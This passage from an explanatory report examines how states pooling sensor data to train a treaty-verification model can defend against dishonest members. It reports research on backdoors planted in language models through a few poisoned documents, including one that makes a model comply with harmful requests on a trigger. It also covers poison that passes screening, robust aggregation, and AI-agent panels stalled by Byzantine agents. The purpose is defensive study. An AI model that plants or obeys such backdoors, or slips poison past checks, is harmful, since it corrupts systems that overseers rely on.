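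G might also withhold the true records that would contradict its lies. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who picks the subset. They find that, for efficient algorithms, how much harder the second adversary is to handle depends greatly on whether the algorithm must work for every possible mix of cases or only for one fixed mix.

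### Why a tiny fraction can be enough

Kearns and Li's limit concerns errors averaged over many cases, while G may care about only one case. A model with an error rate of 0.1 per cent is excellent by most standards, but it is useless against G if all of its errors are about G's laboratory. A backdoor affects the average error even less, and the number of poisoned examples needed to create one may depend little on the size of the pool.

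In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this on large language models (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. To this text they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. They ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

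The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included only 100. Training the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model so that a phrase would make it switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In the fine-tuning tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked.

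The figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in a particular situation, and these may need more examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that follows. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They did not test any model on judging sensor records. The seven states therefore can't use the study to set a safe number of false records, but it does undermine the assumption that a small share of false records in the pool must be harmless.

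### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that even honest records can do harm. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German, all containing the name Michael. The model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without that name, it gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

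Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. In a pool fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so the model can associate the behaviour with either, and training favours the task. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the cue as the better predictor. They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the behaviour that the cue brings out is:

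L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3 per cent. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 63 per cent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76 per cent. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3 per cent.

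The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, not just in language models. After training on 500 mislabelled digits that carried a cue, the classifier misread 9.8 per cent of other digits with the cue. This rose to 60.5 per cent when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the cue to the training data.

In a common pool, honest members supply the kind of clean data that strengthens a backdoor: records of the same task, in the same format, without the cue. A might train a trial model on G's records alone and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor could appear only after the members mixed their records. The members therefore need to test the model they trained on the whole pool.

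More clean data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it made no difference and others in which it weakened the poison. In one of the latter, on human preference data, a general backdoor failed when less than about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. In their own German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones, and at very low concentrations extra clean data weakened the effect again. They mostly fine-tuned two small models and did not test the first stage of training, so it is unknown how common the effect is in larger systems.

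### Screening the examples

The most direct defence is to look for false records before training. Software or human reviewers compare each record with similar ones and set aside those with odd content or a label that does not fit. The model is then trained on the rest. This should catch careless poisoning, such as a thousand records of large runs that G has labelled "permitted".

Screening works less well when the false records look normal or are as numerous as the true ones they contradict. In the pool of 200, a reviewer can see that the labels for night runs conflict but can't tell which ten are false. Hershkovitz adds that routine data cleaning can remove the irregularities that would have revealed tampering, which is a reason to screen the original records before cleaning them.

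Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Earlier experiments described on Anthropic's alignment blog suggest that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle" when one model learns from another's output, because unwanted traits can pass through statistical patterns instead of visible content. In the German experiment, for example, the poisoned data consisted of lists of numbers with no German words.

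In general, a clean screening result shows only that the screen did not recognise anything as false. Some training methods come with a mathematical guarantee of average accuracy despite poisoning. But Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that these guarantees assume future cases resemble the clean training data, and that they do not cover any particular case. A state that wants to know whether G could have changed the verdict on one laboratory needs a different kind of guarantee.

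### Training on separate parts and voting

Levine and Feizi's own method provides one. It limits how much of the system any single record can affect, and it doesn't try to identify the false ones:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k parts. The rule uses only the record's own content, so adding or removing other records cannot move it.
2. The members train a separate model on each part, using a procedure that always produces the same model from the same data.
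3. Every model judges each new case, and the verdict with the most votes wins.

Suppose the pool contains 1,500 records, and the members divide it into 15 parts of about 100 and train one model on each. On a new case, 11 models vote "prohibited" and 4 vote "permitted". Adding or removing one record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Three changed votes would leave the result at 8 to 7, and a fourth could reverse it. So if G slipped in no more than three records, the members can be certain that those records did not change the verdict.

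In general, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for how the system breaks ties. Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, which may fall in a different part. The certificate guarantees that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct, since 11 models trained on honest records can still be wrong.

The guarantee holds whatever the false records contain and however they interact with the clean ones, so the dilution effect cannot defeat it. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors if the cue would not mislead a system trained without poisoned data.

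Its weakness is that the certified numbers are small. Even a unanimous vote of 15 models withstands only seven changes, or less than 0.5 per cent of the pool. Using more parts raises this ceiling, but each model then learns from fewer records and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on three standard image collections:

| Images | Training images | Parts | Added or removed images withstood, for at least half of the test images | Accuracy without an attack |
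|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |

Handwritten digits are so easy to tell apart that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. For images of animals and vehicles, dividing the data into more parts lowered the accuracy and the certificate because the models' predictions matched less often.

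The certificates are considerably larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 parts, the animal and vehicle classifier was 89 per cent accurate, and its answers for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels. A verification system would be in a similar position if sealed sensors signed their readings and the states supplied only the labels.

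*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each record to train several of the voting models in a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least n clean examples to learn a task, a pool of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If that is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and there may not be much more to gain. For the pool of 1,500 records, if a model needs about 100 clean records, N/n is 15, and voting certifies against up to seven poisoned ones.

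A larger pool therefore helps if the members use it to train more models. With 3,000 records and 30 parts of the same size, a unanimous vote would withstand 15 changes. But voting protects a common pool only against a few false records, not against a member that falsifies its whole contribution. One seventh of the 60,000 digits is about 8,600 images, many times the 509 that the method withstands. The rule would scatter those images over nearly all the parts. The members could avoid this if they knew who had supplied each record.

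### Testing against trusted reference data

The members can also test the finished model on cases for which they have trusted reference data, such as inspectors' measurements. If the model gets 300 randomly chosen cases all right, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because a model with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This holds whatever data the model was trained on and however many members lied.

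This is a guarantee about the average, so it offers little protection against subpopulation poisoning. If B's laboratories account for one case in a thousand, a model that is always wrong about those cases but otherwise perfect has a 74 per cent chance of passing. To rule this out, the members would need a separate test for each state, which would take 2,100 cases for all seven.

Passing such tests doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the members don't know which cue to include. Clarke and colleagues' image classifier misread 60.5 per cent of the digits with the cue, but made the same mistake with at most 0.3 per cent of those without it. The voting certificate is stronger in this respect, because it holds for a case with a cue even if nobody knows the cue.

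The members also need to test separately for missed violations and false alarms. To show that the model misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations, they would need about 300 confirmed violations, and a treaty body is unlikely to have that many. They could stage mock violations at sites that inspectors control, but the results would apply to real violations only as far as the mock ones produce similar sensor readings.

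## Learning when each contributor's data is kept separate

If the members record who supplied each example, instead of mixing all the data together, they can judge each state's contribution as a whole. Thousands of examples from one state reveal much more about its honesty than any single example does.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) says that safety arguably requires training only on signed data from known sources. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) examines how much a learner gains from knowing its sources when they differ in quality. The gain is greatest when a few sources reveal the whole truth and the rest reveal nothing. The seven states don't know in advance which sources are good, so they have to compare the sources to find out.

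### Comparing whole datasets

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied n members who each supply k labelled records. Up to f members may replace their entire datasets, and they may know everyone else's data and the learning method when they do so. The honest members' records all come from the same mix of cases. The method has three steps:

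1. For each pair of datasets, find the model whose error rates on the two differ most, out of all the models the system could learn. That difference is the distance between the datasets.
2. Trust a dataset if it lies within a set distance of at least half of the others.
3. Train one model on all the trusted datasets together.

Suppose each of the seven states supplies 100 records: 40 large fermenter runs, 40 small ones, 10 night runs and 10 weekend runs. Night runs are prohibited and weekend runs permitted, but F and G swap those two labels. A model that has learned the true rule makes no errors on A's records and 20 on G's, so the distance between the two datasets is 0.2. The five honest datasets are close to one another. F and G are close only to each other, and the method excludes both because each dataset must be close to three others.

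The method works whenever fewer than half of the members are dishonest. If three of seven members lie, each liar has only two accomplices, so a dataset that is close to three others must be close to at least one honest one, and training on it does little harm. As the honest datasets grow, chance differences between them shrink, so the members can lower the permitted distance without excluding anyone honest. G can therefore escape detection only by falsifying its data so slightly that the model is hardly affected.

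Writing ε for the dishonest share f/n, the final model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most about

1/√((n − f) × k) + ε/√k

when constant and logarithmic factors are left out. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest records, and the second is the cost of the liars. With two liars among seven and 10,000 records from each state, the sum is 0.0073. An honest state that trained on its own records alone would have a comparable figure of 1/√k, or 0.01, so it gains by cooperating even though two of its partners are lying. With a million records each, the sum falls to 0.0007.

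For a common pool, Kearns and Li's limit with the same two liars is an error rate of two in five, however many records there are. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that confining the liars to their own datasets does not by itself remove such a limit. If the members merge the datasets and then apply any ordinary learning method, there is a mix of cases for which the error exceeds ε/(8(1 − ε)) with a probability of more than one in twenty. For two liars among seven, that threshold is an error rate of 5 per cent, and more data does not reduce it.

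Only larger datasets help, because adding members does not remove the error that liars cause if the dishonest share stays the same. Even with thousands of members, the error can still exceed ε/(8k). The guarantee is also weaker if G can inspect all the datasets before deciding whom to bribe. Its second term then uses the fourth root of ε instead of ε, although Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this difference.

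The theorem does not account for the computation required, and searching every possible model for the one that best separates two datasets may be impractical. The theorem also concerns average error, so it does not rule out a backdoor. If G adds a cue to 1 per cent of its records and labels them falsely, the distance between its dataset and an honest one is only about 0.01, which may be within the permitted range.

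### Why a batch is harder to fake than a record

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) shows how accuracy depends on the size of each contribution in a simpler task, estimating how often each of several things happens. For example, the states might want to know what share of sensor alarms comes from routine maintenance. Each member supplies a batch of k observations, and a share ε of the batches may be false.

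Suppose the true share is 50 per cent. Honest batches of 100 alarms will mostly show between 40 and 60 per cent, so G can report 60 without standing out. If the members average seven batches, this moves the result by 1.4 percentage points. Honest batches of 10,000 alarms will mostly show between 49 and 51 per cent, so G can report only 51 without standing out, which moves the average by 0.14 points. The largest error a liar can report unnoticed is proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of alarms in a batch, so the liars' combined effect is about ε/√k.

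Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can reliably achieve an error below ε/√(2k), even with an unlimited number of batches, where ε is the fraction of batches that are false and k is the number of observations in each batch. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. With one false batch in seven, the limit is 0.10 if each batch holds a single observation, 0.014 if it holds 50 and 0.0014 if it holds 5,000.

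They also give a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit, but their proof requires fewer than one false batch in 900. That condition suits the setting they had in mind, millions of people typing on phones, but a group of seven states would fail it with a single false member. The method's running time also grows exponentially with the number of categories, because it estimates the probability of every possible set of them, which means about a thousand sets for 10 categories and a trillion for 40. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) looks for faster methods. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) studies a version of the problem and aims for an error of about ε√(log(1/ε)/k), which is only slightly larger than the limit.

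Honest members may also differ from one another. If their true frequencies are up to η from the common target, the lower limit becomes 2η + ε/√(2k). Larger batches shrink only the second term.

### Sending updates instead of records

States may refuse to hand over raw sensor records. Federated learning lets them keep those records and share only changes to a model. A coordinator sends every member the current model. Each member uses its own records to calculate how the model's parameters should change, then sends back those changes, called an update. The coordinator combines the updates, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

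The usual way to combine updates is to average them, but one dishonest member can distort an average of updates as easily as an average of sensor readings. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no fixed weighted sum of updates can tolerate even one dishonest member.

Suppose the model has two parameters, and the seven states send these updates:

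| Member | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| E | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| F and G (each) | −6.0 | 9.0 |

The honest average is (1.0, 2.0), but the average of all seven is (−1.0, 4.0), which pushes the first parameter in the wrong direction. Three well-known rules do better:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
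- The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the rest.
- Krum chooses one member's whole update. In the version defined in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, after discarding the f furthest updates. The update with the lowest score wins. Here A scores 0.54, B and C 0.64, D and E 1.79, and F and G about 284.

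| Rule | Result when f = 2 | Condition | Largest f when n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (−1.0, 4.0) | No dishonest members | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.9, 2.1) | f < n/2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.83, 2.13) | f < n/2 | 3 |
| Krum, original version | (1.0, 2.0) | f < (n − 2)/2 | 2 |
| Krum, adapted version | (1.0, 2.0) | f < n/2 | 3 |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives the two conditions for Krum. For the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves an error of about ε/√k plus the usual error from learning on all the records. The ε/√k term, which comes from the liars, has the same form as when the members compare whole datasets. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and the trimmed mean as simple and fast, but not optimal for models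 with many parameters.

F and G were easy to exclude because they exaggerated. Suppose they copy D's update instead, so that three members send (0.6, 2.3). Krum now gives D's update a score of 0.50 and A's a score of 0.54, so it selects D's. F and G have sent only what an honest member also sent, but they have moved the model away from the honest average. If they do this in every round, the model will fit D's laboratories better and everyone else's worse.

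Krum is also wasteful, because it discards all the updates but one. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which 1,000 participants with differing data trained an image classifier. Averaging gave an accuracy of 86.6 per cent and Krum only 46.9 per cent. A variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates reached 86.2 per cent, the trimmed mean 86.6 and the median 84.2.

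### How honest differences lower the limit

The limit of one half assumes that honest members' updates are fairly similar. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found how it changes when they are not. Take the average squared distance between each honest update and the honest average, and call it the spread. Their assumption is that, whatever the model's current parameters,

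spread ≤ c + B² × (length of the honest average update)²

In this formula, c and B are fixed numbers, and B has nothing to do with state B. The constant c allows for disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, where the honest average is zero. B measures how fast disagreement may grow as the model moves away from that point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee any level of accuracy unless

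f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

If B is zero, the limit is one half. Suppose instead that the model has one parameter, c is negligible, and the five honest states send the updates −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 1, and their spread is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. If the ratio never exceeds 2, B² is 2 and the limit is one quarter. A group of seven can therefore tolerate only one liar, because two would be 29 per cent of the group, which is above the limit.

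| B² | Limit on the dishonest share | Largest f when n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 0 |

The proof relies on two situations that the coordinator cannot tell apart. Suppose two states' data strongly favour setting a parameter to 10, two others' strongly favour 0, and the remaining three weakly favour 0. If the first two are honest and the second two are lying, the best setting for the honest states is close to 10, because the remaining three have such a weak preference. If the first two are lying instead, the best setting is 0. The coordinator receives the same updates in both cases, so any setting it chooses is wrong in at least one of them. B limits how much the strength of honest preferences can vary, and once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the two best settings can be arbitrarily far apart.

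Even below the limit, liars cause some error that no method can avoid. This error is proportional to c × f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With one liar among seven contributors, the fraction rises from 1/5 when B is 0 to 1 when B is 2, so the same liar can cause five times as much unavoidable error.

Allouah and colleagues also tested an extreme case. Ten honest participants, each holding examples of only one digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits alongside one to nine dishonest participants. All four combining rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, failed once the dishonest share exceeded one quarter. Data in a treaty group could be similarly divided if one state mostly makes vaccines, another brews enzymes and a third runs research laboratories.

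Some of the differences between honest members are due to chance and shrink as each member uses more records. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* that, in linear regression, the equivalent of B² falls in proportion to the number of fresh records each member uses per round. With enough records, training converges as long as fewer than half the members are dishonest. But if the honest members' data follow different rules, some error remains however many records they use. The result also assumes that all honest members' inputs vary in the same standard way, which would not be true of states with different kinds of laboratories.

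Another approach is to mix the updates before combining them. In "bucketing", the coordinator averages small groups of updates and applies the median or another rule to the group averages, which differ less than the original updates. However, one false update corrupts its whole group's average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that groups of two can reduce the share of false contributors a rule can tolerate from one half to one quarter. *ProDiGy* (2025) scores updates by their proximity and dissimilarity, and reports that this kept models useful in tests where leading rules failed. Such rules may do better against known attacks, but the limit of 1/(2 + B²) applies to every rule.

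### The honest member with unusual data

Suppose D is an honest state whose emergency vaccine plant runs at night, as the treaty permits. D labels its night runs "permitted", but every other state's night runs are prohibited work. D's dataset is far from the other honest ones, so the method that compares datasets would exclude it. The trimmed mean would drop D's values, and Krum would rarely select its update unless liars copied it. The finished model would flag D's plant as a violation because it never learned from D's records.

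These methods measure only how far a member's data is from the majority's, so they can't show that an excluded member lied. G's false labels could look exactly like D's true ones. Farhadkhani and colleagues raise the same problem for online platforms, where discarding outliers can mean ignoring the views of minorities. They also note that where the truth is unclear, a manipulator can always insist that its data is honest.

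One answer is to give each member its own model. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao for members who see different mixes of cases but share one correct labelling rule. Qiao showed that it is possible to learn a good model for each honest member despite the liars, but not a single good model for all of them. Separate models suit a phone keyboard, but in a verification system they would let G supply the examples for the model that judges G. The states could instead record more about each case, such as whether a plant is licensed for emergency production, so that D's night runs no longer look like everyone else's. They would then need someone other than D to confirm the licence.

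### False records and false updates

A dishonest member can follow the training procedure correctly but use false records, or it can ignore its records and send any update it likes. The second option seems more dangerous because the member can react to what the others do. The others might therefore demand proof that each update came from the sender's records.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this would often achieve little. They consider systems in which each member has a model of its own that is tied to a shared one, and in which a member that supplies enough honest data always ends up with the model it prefers. The training problem must also be convex, meaning roughly that it has no false optimum where training could get stuck. Under these conditions, if one member can steer the shared model to a target by sending false updates that settle down over time, it can get as close as it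 likes to the same target with false records. The argument has two steps:

1. False updates that settle down have the same final effect as claiming, in every round, to hold one particular false model.
2. The system learns whatever model a member's data supports. G can therefore label a large set of cases according to that false model and train on them as the rules require.

G could then hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly. In their experiments, remarkably few false records were enough. Such systems usually penalise the squared distance between a member's model and the shared one, which gives members with extreme models more influence. They found that penalising the unsquared distance is a simple protection because it limits every member's influence.

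The equivalence concerns only where training ends up, so it does not cover every kind of harm. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well a model handles new cases by measuring the effect of changing a single honest record. For convex problems with f dishonest members out of n, poisoned data worsens this measure in proportion to f/(n − f), which never exceeds 1 while the dishonest members are a minority. When at least a third of the members are dishonest, false updates can worsen it in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2. Members who send false updates can also adapt them as training proceeds, whereas those who poison data must choose their records beforehand. It is therefore still worth requiring members to commit to their datasets before training starts and to prove that their updates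 follow from them.

### How many dishonest participants to expect

Much of this research assumes that a large share of participants is dishonest, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic. They found that earlier work on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy assumed 20 to 50 per cent. Their example is Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker who controlled a quarter of them would have 250 million devices. They consider 0.1 per cent realistic for poisoned data and 0.01 per cent for false updates, which require breaking into the device itself.

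At those levels, even plain averaging kept most of its accuracy. Poisoned data reduced the accuracy of a handwriting model from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent, and false updates reduced it to 73.4 per cent. The second loss is substantial given that only one participant in 10,000 was dishonest, but robust rules nearly eliminated it. Even with 1 per cent of participants dishonest, models trained with those rules lost less than 1 per cent of accuracy in most settings. Farhadkhani and colleagues, however, expect most online data to be crafted for a purpose, and cite the roughly 6 billion fake accounts that Facebook reported removing in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator has already dealt with fake accounts, which explains part of the disagreement.

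Neither estimate fits a group of seven states, where one dishonest member is 14 per cent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider groups of 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals. They found poisoned data completely ineffective in these groups, even when contributions were simply averaged. They think false updates are unlikely because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. In a verification system, however, the main worry is that a member will break its agreement, and G already controls its own computers, so it doesn't need to break into them. They also tested only attacks on overall accuracy, whereas G would probably prefer a targeted error or a backdoor.

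They found that limiting how many records each participant may contribute was a highly effective defence against poisoned data, and this finding does apply to the seven states. The states could adopt such a limit, and the only drawback would be losing some honest records.

### Combining separately trained models

The members can also train a complete model on each state's records and use only what the models have in common. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues do this with language models in *Defense via Consensus* (2026). They fine-tune one "teacher" model on each source's data. For every training question, the teachers jointly generate a new answer, one word or word fragment at a time. In the simplest version, each possible next word gets the lowest probability any teacher assigns to it, and the system rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the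 original model on the new answers.

In one test, two sources each taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also passed on a hidden preference for pandas and the other a hidden preference for eagles. The preferences came from lists of numbers that never mentioned the animals, so no one could have filtered them out by reading the data. The final model kept the jokes and largely lost the preferences. In another test, the final model kept a useful skill, classifying requests, but gave less of the unsafe medical advice that had come with the training data.

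The method assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. It tolerates a dishonest source falsifying any amount of its own data, whereas voting among models trained on parts of a common pool withstands only a few false records.

Requiring unanimity can let one member change a verification system's verdict. Suppose that six teachers give a record a 90 per cent chance of being "prohibited" and a 10 per cent chance of being "permitted", while G's teacher gives 5 and 95. The lowest figures for the two verdicts are 5 and 10 per cent, which rescale to 33 and 67. G alone has changed the verdict to "permitted", because the rule that stops one source from adding a behaviour also lets one source block it. Narang and colleagues offer a quorum version that does not need every source's support, and a group that expects some members to lie would need something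 like it.

### When most members are dishonest

Keeping each contributor's data separate does not remove the limit of one half, because the false half can still mirror the true one. But *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a learner can often still produce a short list of candidates that includes a nearly correct one.

The list can be short because each candidate model must fit the data of enough states. Suppose the members know only that at least two of the seven states are honest. A correct model must then fit the data of at least two states. If A and B are honest, C and D supply data that fit one false model, and E, F and G supply data that fit another, there are three candidates. Seven states cannot form more than three separate groups of two or more. In general, if a share h of the data is honest, the list needs about 1/h candidates, as long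 as the candidates differ enough that the same data cannot support several of them.

Inspectors can then use trusted reference data to pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified examples proportional to log m. Suppose each wrong candidate misjudges at least 20 per cent of cases and the right one misjudges none. With three candidates, 17 randomly chosen inspection records give at least a 95 per cent chance of ruling out both wrong ones, because 2 × 0.8^17 is about 0.045. With 300 candidates, 39 records would be enough. The inspectors need far fewer records than they would to train a model from scratch, because the candidates are learned from the untrusted data.

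Knowing who supplied each record also makes the list easier to compute. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studies linear regression when only a share h of the batches is genuine. Its method finds a list of about 1/h² candidates in reasonable time if each batch has somewhat more than 1/h records. There is evidence that no such method exists without batches. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) looks for methods that need smaller batches or give more accurate results.

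Even the best candidate on a short list may be inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get a more accurate candidate by allowing a longer list, when estimating the average of data that follows a bell curve. The list's length grows exponentially with (log(1/h))²/error², and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better. Halving the error therefore raises the length roughly to its fourth power, for example from 10 candidates to 10,000. The number of trusted examples needed to choose among them grows only about sixteenfold and does not depend on how many quantities each example contains. However, the amount of untrusted data needed can be enormous.

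Random inspection records are much less useful when a false model differs from the true one only at G's laboratory, because few of the records would come from there. Inspectors could instead run both models on incoming readings and visit the sites where the verdicts differ. If G lets the inspectors in, a single visit to the laboratory might then show which model is false.

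## Panels of AI agents and the errors they share

So far the states have judged each flag themselves. If the shared model raises thousands of flags a year, they may leave much of this work to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read material, exchange messages and act on their own. Suppose each of the seven states appoints one agent, and the agents discuss and vote on each flag. The agents may fail to follow a protocol even when nobody is lying. They may also all make the same mistake, in which case their vote is little more reliable than one agent's judgment.

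### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether AI agents can reach consensus in a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent announces a number and a reason for it, reads the other announcements and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is a valid consensus only if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

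The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Even with no dishonest agents, only 41.6 per cent of games ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Warning the agents that dishonest agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although every agent in those games was honest.

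All the agents see the same announcements, so a few lines of ordinary code would have succeeded every time by having each agent adopt the lowest number from the first round.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on the larger model. The Byzantine agents could announce any number but had to send the same message to everyone. Adding even one made the success rate collapse. The failures were mainly of liveness, because the honest agents kept changing their proposals or failed to stop before time ran out. They rarely settled on an invalid number. With four Byzantine agents among twelve, ending the game took eight votes, so if the Byzantine agents refused to stop, a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. G could therefore benefit from stalling a panel, without getting it to agree on a false result, if a stall means that no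 ruling is made against G.

The game's validity rule is a form of honest-input validity. With 51 possible numbers, no protocol can guarantee it against even one liar unless there are at least 52 agents. This limit doesn't explain the stalling, which was common even without liars. The experiment covered only one dishonest strategy and one family of models.

### Leaving agreement to ordinary software

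Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an even smaller model. The honest agents only had to finish with the same number, whoever had proposed it. A theorem shows that a suitable protocol can protect 15 honest members against up to seven dishonest ones. The agents agreed in seven of ten trials with no dishonest agents, in one of ten with two, and in three of ten with four. These results are consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that a language model will follow such a protocol when asked to cooperate.

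The remedy was a filter written in ordinary code. For B dishonest agents, it removes the B highest and B lowest numbers before an honest agent sees the rest. With this filter, the agents agreed in almost every trial. The exact count did not matter much. When the filter removed six numbers from each end, the agents agreed in all ten trials whether there were zero, two or four dishonest agents.

The filter worked even when more than seven agents were dishonest. Anand and Pappas explain that the theoretical limit assumes the worst possible adversary, whereas their dishonest agents gave numbers towards the ends of the range, which the filter removes. The dishonest agents also did not know about the filter, which an agent could evade by keeping its numbers within the honest range.

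The seven states could therefore use agents only to judge the evidence, and let a conventional protocol collect and count the votes. This would avoid most of the stalling but would not improve the judgements.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) that AI agents can do well even when six of seven are malicious, far beyond the one-third limit. In their first experiment, a fully connected group of seven gave the right answer to nine of ten school maths problems. They then weighted answers by confidence, so that agents adopted answers from more confident neighbours and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence.

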